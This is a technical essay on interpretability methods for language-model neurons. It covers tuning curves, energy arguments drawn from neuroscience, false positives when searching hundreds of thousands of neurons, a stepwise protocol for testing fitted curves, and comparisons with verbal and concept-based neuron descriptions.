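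Activations with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged. If the gate value is 3 and the linear value is 2 in half the contexts and −2 in the other half, the activations are 5.7 and −5.7. Their average is zero, so the tuning curve is flat even though the neuron responds strongly in every context.

Cancellation would hide superposition too. Suppose a unit takes the value 1 for one feature and −1 for another, and each feature occurs independently 1% of the time. Shi and colleagues' formulas give an R² of 0.99 for reading either feature from only the part of the unit's range that has that feature's sign, but the best straight-line readout of the whole range has an R² of only 0.5.

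For large activations, two curves may be enough. The gate is then usually positive, and Swish(x_gate) is close to x_gate, so the activation is roughly

x_gate · x_in = [(x_in + x_gate)² − (x_in − x_gate)²] / 4.

If both values are positive and similar in size, the second square is small and the neuron mostly responds to the direction w_in + w_gate. If the linear value is negative, the first square is small and the neuron responds to w_in − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. This split would miss the "again" neuron.

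A curve for each combination should come with a second curve showing how often that combination occurs. Suppose a neuron's gate is always positive, and its linear value varies widely but averages −1 for small numbers and 1 for large ones. A curve that averages only the positive activations will be too flat, because it includes small numbers only in the contexts where their activation happened to be positive. The second curve shows the missing part of the response, which is that small numbers produce positive activations less often than large ones.

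### Does the biological argument apply?

Biological constraints may favor giving each variable its own neuron. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* argues that single-neuron tuning is informative because firing rates can't be negative and spikes use energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves a version of this for neurons that respond linearly to independent variables.

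The x and y example shows how it works. If each neuron encodes one variable, the rates are x + 1 and y + 1, since adding 1 is just enough to keep them from going negative. If energy is the average squared rate, the cost is

2 · (1/3 + 1) = 2.67,

where 1/3 is the variance of x or y. Now let the neurons encode (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which have the same variance. Their lowest value is −√2, so each needs a baseline of √2, and the cost rises to

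2 · (1/3 + 2) = 4.67.

Mixing uses 75% more energy because x and y can both be extreme at once, which requires a higher baseline. If they can't, the result reverses. For example, if x and y are evenly spread over the diamond where |x| + |y| is at most 1, separate neurons use 2.33 units of energy and mixed ones use 1.33. The theory therefore predicts separate neurons only if the variables roughly fill a square.

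This condition makes the theory harder to test. The many mixed cells in the entorhinal cortex don't refute the theory, because an animal's position, heading and speed may not occur in every combination. A convincing test would first measure the variables' joint distribution and then predict which cells should mix them. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes its wider thesis as far from substantiated.

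Most of the premises don't hold for MLP neurons in current language models. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's, so it doesn't need a baseline. Energy use in the example is then 0.67 for both separate and mixed neurons, so saving energy gives no reason to prefer either. Ordinary training also doesn't penalise activations. It often penalises the sum of the squared weights, but rotating the weights doesn't change that sum.

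The nonlinearity does act on each neuron separately, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why neurons gave much smaller circuits than the MLP's output did. Rotating the neurons' activations at random and repeating the search would test this more directly, because neurons and outputs differ in other ways too. Even if the explanation is right, it only makes neurons better units than random directions and doesn't mean that each neuron encodes one variable.

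None of these premises holds in the residual stream. Its values can be negative, and no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates individually. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that rotating the stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it gives a different network with exactly the same outputs.

Training may still favour some axes. Adam, a common method for training language models, scales the update to each weight separately, so its results depend on the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter transformer less well after random rotations of its weights. In a smaller matrix problem, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but made it neither better nor worse on average. So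 the axes can affect the outcome of training even if they aren't meaningful.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) provides the best evidence that a language model's own axes mean something. Across many models, the original axes matched those of other models, human brain scans and linguistic features better than randomly rotated axes did. But matching better than a random rotation is a much weaker requirement than having a clear tuning curve.

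### When to fit a direction or a subspace

In the residual stream, fitting a direction usually makes more sense than fitting a coordinate. If the variable follows a curved path, as months and character counts do, one direction is not enough, because two distant points on the path can have the same value along that direction. The fit should then describe the path within a subspace of several dimensions.

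A direction can also be the better choice in an MLP if a neuron's curve for one variable shifts when another variable changes, and combining neurons removes the shift. Combining them after the nonlinearity may not remove it, even if combining them before does. For example, if two ReLU neurons have pre-activations x + y and x − y, half the sum of the pre-activations is x. At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the pre-activations are 1.5 and −0.5, and half their sum is 0.5. The activations are 1.5 and 0, so half their sum is 0.75.

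It also makes sense to look beyond single neurons in early layers, where features represented by single neurons are usually rarer. For strong activations in later layers, neurons are a sensible starting point, and their results are easier to compare between laboratories because nobody has to train a dictionary first.

Fitting a direction risks overfitting more than fitting a neuron does. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a weighted sum of them can almost always reproduce any 40 values exactly, including the numbers 1 to 40 in shuffled order. Reducing the data first to six dimensions, the number that captured 95% of the variance in the line-breaking study, leaves only six weights and a constant to fit. The experimenter should choose those dimensions without using the held-out numbers, or the test data will influence the fit.

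## How should a fitted curve be tested in a transformer?

A transformer is easier to study than a brain in several ways. A researcher can run as many texts as the computing budget allows, record every neuron on each of them, and overwrite any neuron's activation to see how the output changes. The same text gives the same activation every time, so there is no trial noise.

This changes what a low R² means. The true formula for a biological neuron can score badly on single trials because spikes are unpredictable. In a transformer, a formula that took account of everything relevant in the text would score 1, so a lower score always means that something is missing. It could be the shape of the curve or another variable. To find out which, a researcher can run each number in many texts and split the variance of the activations:

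total variance = variance between the averages for different numbers + average variance within each number.

The first term divided by the total is the highest R² that any curve for number can reach. Suppose this maximum is 0.40 and a Gaussian bump reaches 0.36. The bump then captures 90% of the neuron's tuning to number, and a better formula could raise R² by at most 0.04. The remaining 60% of the total variance comes from the rest of the text.

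### The best of 442,368 neurons

Researchers who record every neuron usually search through all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark count 27 layers of 16,384 neurons in GPT-J, or 442,368 in total. (They also mention 28 MLPs, which would make 458,752, but the difference hardly matters here.) If none of these neurons responded to the size of a number, about 4,400 would still pass a test at p < 0.01. If 10,000 passed in a real search, about 44% of them could be false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests learned features with a method that limits this percentage.

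Researchers often report only the best neuron, so it helps to know how well the best one would fit by chance. If a neuron's activations are Gaussian and unrelated to the number, its squared correlation over n numbers follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2) distribution, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. The table gives the correlation that one neuron in 442,368 would exceed by chance.

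| Distinct numbers tested | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation by chance | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

With 40 numbers, a correlation of 0.65 in the data used for the search is therefore no evidence of tuning. The threshold must be 0.71 to keep the risk of any false positive at 5%. Searching one layer instead of all 27 lowers the highest correlation expected by chance only to 0.57, so testing more numbers helps more than searching fewer neurons.

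Flexible formulas make the problem worse. With 40 numbers, the best R² by chance is about 0.45 for a straight line, 0.50 for a parabola and 0.59 for a Fourier series with five parameters. Combining several units also makes the problem worse. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) describe genetic data from 90 people, in which a standard method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements and matched the activity of one gene with a correlation of 0.92. They argue that this correlation should be compared with the one that the best 25 measurements reach for a random target, which can also be very high.

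Testing a curve on more texts doesn't help if they contain the same numbers. If a researcher puts 40 numbers into 1,000 templates and records 40,000 activations, the correlation still has only 40 independent points, because a neuron can have an arbitrary but stable response to each number. Averaging over templates only measures that response more precisely. In ordinary text, tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so the effective sample size is also much smaller than the number of tokens. Researchers should therefore hold out whole documents rather than random tokens.

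### One unit, several descriptions

Testing on held-out data from the same source can't show whether a result holds for other sources. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with that early language model. The researchers found the sentences that gave the highest values for number 221 of the 768 values in BERT's summary of a sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events or began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

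Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for such units, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also drew something close to a tuning curve. They sorted each unit's values into five groups, from lowest to highest, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. In any one dataset, it did so for 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, compared with about 0.5% expected if the datasets were unrelated. Some relations therefore hold across datasets, but a researcher with only one dataset would find more than ten times as many.

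These units were coordinates of BERT's final state rather than MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that MLP neurons that promote a specific next token are less likely to mislead in this way, especially if the examples come from several kinds of text. It concedes that the problem could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

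Learned features can also depend on the dataset. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a feature that fires on proper names and academic settings and marks truth only within one dataset. A unit's role can change even when its tuning curve stays the same. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 small that responded to particular names when the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Under new wording and other changes to the prompts, these features could fire as before but have much less effect on the model's answer.

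### Step 1: Cross the numbers with the contexts

To test whether an MLP neuron is tuned to number, a researcher could write perhaps 20 templates and put every number from 10 to 99 into each. Because every number appears in the same templates, the context can't create a false preference for certain numbers. The table shows the activations of an invented neuron for three numbers in three templates.

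| | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The number is n" | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| "Page n" | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| "She is n years old" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The tuning curve has a clear peak at 20, but no curve based on number alone can explain more than 50% of the variance. The template explains another 17%, and the remaining 33% is the interaction between number and template. A single run of each text measures this interaction exactly, because a transformer has none of the trial noise that would be mixed with it in single measurements from a brain.

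A large interaction means that one curve can't describe the neuron in all contexts, however well it fits the averages. If the interaction is small, we know only that the curve holds across these templates. Crossing values with templates also creates unusual texts, such as one about a schoolchild aged 97, and the neuron may not respond to them as it does to normal text.

### Step 2: Compare several formulas

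The researcher then fits several curves, where s is the number:

| Curve | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | a | 1 |
| Linear | a + b·s | 2 |
| Saturating | a + b / (1 + e^(−(s − m)/w)) | 4 |
| Bump | a + b · exp(−(s − m)² / 2w²) | 4 |
| Periodic | a + b · cos(2π(s − m)/T) | 4 |
| Free-form | a separate average for each number | 90 |

The height b can be negative, so the bump formula also covers dips. To compare the first five curves, the researcher fits them to some of the numbers and scores them on the others. The free-form curve can't predict the response to a number that was left out, but it can predict responses to the same numbers in new templates. Its score there shows how well any curve for number could do. If the best of the five curves scores much lower than the free-form curve in the new templates, it has the wrong shape.

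The comparison identifies the shape only within the tested range. Between 10 and 99, a wave with a period of 180 and a peak at 55 looks much like a broad bump. Above 145, only the wave rises again, so testing three-digit numbers would distinguish the two.

### Step 3: Choose and score on different data

If the researcher found the neuron by searching, the search should use different numbers and templates from those used to fit and compare the curves. The final score should come from a third set with new templates and a new format, such as "twenty" instead of "20", because a random split of the same texts would leave any quirks of their wording in the test set.

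A good final score makes it unlikely that the tuning is an accident of the search or of one phrasing. If the score drops sharply only for spelled-out numbers, the neuron may still be tuned to numbers written in digits, which is a narrower but valid finding.

The score doesn't show that the chosen neuron is special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that a common method for picking a few neurons chooses arbitrarily among those with correlated activations. Repeating the search with other random splits would show whether the same neuron keeps coming up or many neurons could take its place.

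### Step 4: Shuffle the labels and test an untrained model

Next, the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the search, with the number labels shuffled. If the real result is better than all 199 shuffled results, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

When a researcher shuffles the number labels to test a fitted curve, all texts with the same number must receive the same new label. Suppose a neuron has an arbitrary response to each of 90 numbers, and the response is the same in all 20 templates. Across such neurons, the correlation between response and number size will have a standard deviation of about 0.11 by chance. If the researcher shuffles all 1,800 texts independently, the shuffled correlations will have a standard deviation of only 0.024, and about two thirds of these neurons will appear significant at the 5% level.

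Digits can cause the same error. If a neuron responds arbitrarily to each first digit, its curve from 10 to 99 has only nine independent values. A stricter shuffle would therefore move whole blocks of ten numbers.

An untrained copy of the model provides the other baseline, since random weights can also produce real tuning. For example, some tokenizers split 17, 27 and 37 into separate digits, so all three end in the same token. An untrained neuron may respond to them similarly and appear to have a period of 10. If the curves fit the trained model's neurons no better than the untrained model's, training may not have produced the tuning. Even a better fit doesn't show that the model uses the tuning.

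### Step 5: Measure R² on ordinary text

Testing on the templates shows how well the curve fits when everything except the number is balanced. Testing on ordinary text shows how much of the neuron's usual activity the curve accounts for, which can be far less. For example, if numbers make up 2% of tokens, and the neuron's average squared activation is 10 on numbers and 1 on other tokens, only 17% of its total squared activation falls on numbers. The researcher should report this percentage along with the R² for the number tokens.

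The amount of text needed depends on the precision required. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that for neurons in a vision network, most scores approach their final values at a rate of about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples.

A high R² on ordinary text could come from an omitted variable, because numbers of different sizes tend to appear with different words. The templates avoid this problem but may be unlike the text the model normally processes. A curve that fits both well is therefore much more convincing than one that fits only one of them well.

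### Step 6: Replace the activation

Finally, the researcher puts the fitted value in place of the neuron's real activation and measures the change in the model's loss. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the following score for vision networks:

score = 1 − Σ|L(fitted) − L(real)| / Σ|L(mean) − L(real)|.

L(real) is the loss with the neuron's real activation, L(fitted) is the loss with the fitted value, and L(mean) is the loss with the neuron's average activation. The sums run over all inputs. A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit that does no better than the average scores 0.

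This score is hard to raise. If the loss changes in proportion to the size of the error in the activation, a fit with a correlation of r should score about 1 − √(1 − r²). An R² of 0.75 would then give a score of only 0.5. The formula agrees well with Oikarinen and Weng's results for one network, where their explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 and an average score of 0.073, compared with the 0.074 that the formula predicts.

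Even a nearly perfect R² may not be enough for a task that requires precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's internal states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. This leaves a typical error of about 1.6, so the combined error of two numbers is less than half a unit only about 18% of the time. When they used the line to add numbers with sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

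A fit can also pass the test on one task and fail on another. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their number helix with a baseline that assumed no formula and kept only the state's main dimensions, as many as the helix used. When inserted into GPT-J, the helix restored more of the correct answer's score than the baseline on addition, but less on multiplication by 1.5.

The replacement may have little effect because the neuron doesn't matter much or because other units carry the same information. When Munigety switched off fifteen name features at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Both sums in the score can be tiny for a single neuron, so it makes sense to replace similarly tuned neurons as a group.

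A successful replacement shows that the curve preserves what the neuron contributes on these texts, but not that the contribution is about number. To test whether it is, the researcher can set the activation to the value the curve predicts for a different number and check whether the model's answer moves towards that number. A negative result is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that raising the activation of a single neuron selective for a concept damaged the model's output without producing the concept, whereas pushing the residual stream along a direction for the concept did produce it.

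### How do verbal explanations compare?

Researchers usually score verbal descriptions of neurons by simulation. Choi, Huang and colleagues used this method on every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). One model reads 10 to 20 of the text excerpts that activate a neuron most and writes several possible descriptions. Another model, the simulator, reads a description and a new excerpt and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the researchers keep the description with the highest score.

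On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The simulator had been trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have raised the automated scores. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

These scores don't show how well the descriptions work on ordinary text, because the test for each neuron used its 20 most activating excerpts and only five random ones. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and a description picks out 90% of the tokens where it is on and 1% of the others. If the neuron is on for 10% of the test tokens, the correlation is 0.89. If it is on for 0.1% of them, the correlation is 0.27, because the description wrongly picks about eleven tokens for every one it picks correctly.

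Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a replacement test on verbal descriptions in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M. A language model predicted each feature's activation from its description. The main problem was false alarms. If the language model had been right about 99% of the inactive features, it would still have wrongly activated about 330, ten times the number that should be active. In practice it was right about only 80%. Even after Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, Pythia's loss rose about as much as when they replaced the transcoder's output with zeros.

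A tuning curve for number doesn't predict how a neuron responds to text without numbers. A good description of a number neuron would therefore probably need both a phrase for when the neuron is active, such as "ages in years", and a curve for how strongly it responds to each number.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a newer method that describes the model's whole internal state at one token, rather than a single unit, using ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary. One model turns the state into a description, and another rebuilds the state from it. According to Munigety's summary of the original work, the rebuilt states account for 60 to 80% of the variance in large models, but the descriptions also include false claims about the text. The method can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a tuning experiment can't do, but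 it doesn't give a formula for how a particular neuron's response changes between 30 and 35.

### Adding concepts together

Oikarinen and Weng's explanations combine words with numbers. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, for example

activation = w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(pet),

where P is the probability that the concept is present in an image. They fit the weights to the neuron's whole range of activations and score the result on held-out images.

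The whole range of activations matters because the strongest ones account for little of what a neuron does. In ResNet-50, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for, on average, 1.5% of its effect on the network's accuracy and loss. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, so a description based on its top images would miss its response to dogs. The weighted sums had about twice the correlation of the best earlier method, but their low replacement scores show that they still missed most of each neuron's behaviour.

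For a quantity such as number, a weighted sum of concepts would need a separate concept for each range, such as "numbers near 20". A tuning curve can replace all of these with one term. The sum can also include the context, which a tuning curve averages out. For the invented neuron in step 1, let f(s) be 1 at 20 and 0 at 10 and 30, and let A and B be 1 for the first and second templates respectively and 0 otherwise. The formula

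activation = 2 + 6 · A · f(s) + 3 · B · f(s)

then gives all nine activations exactly.
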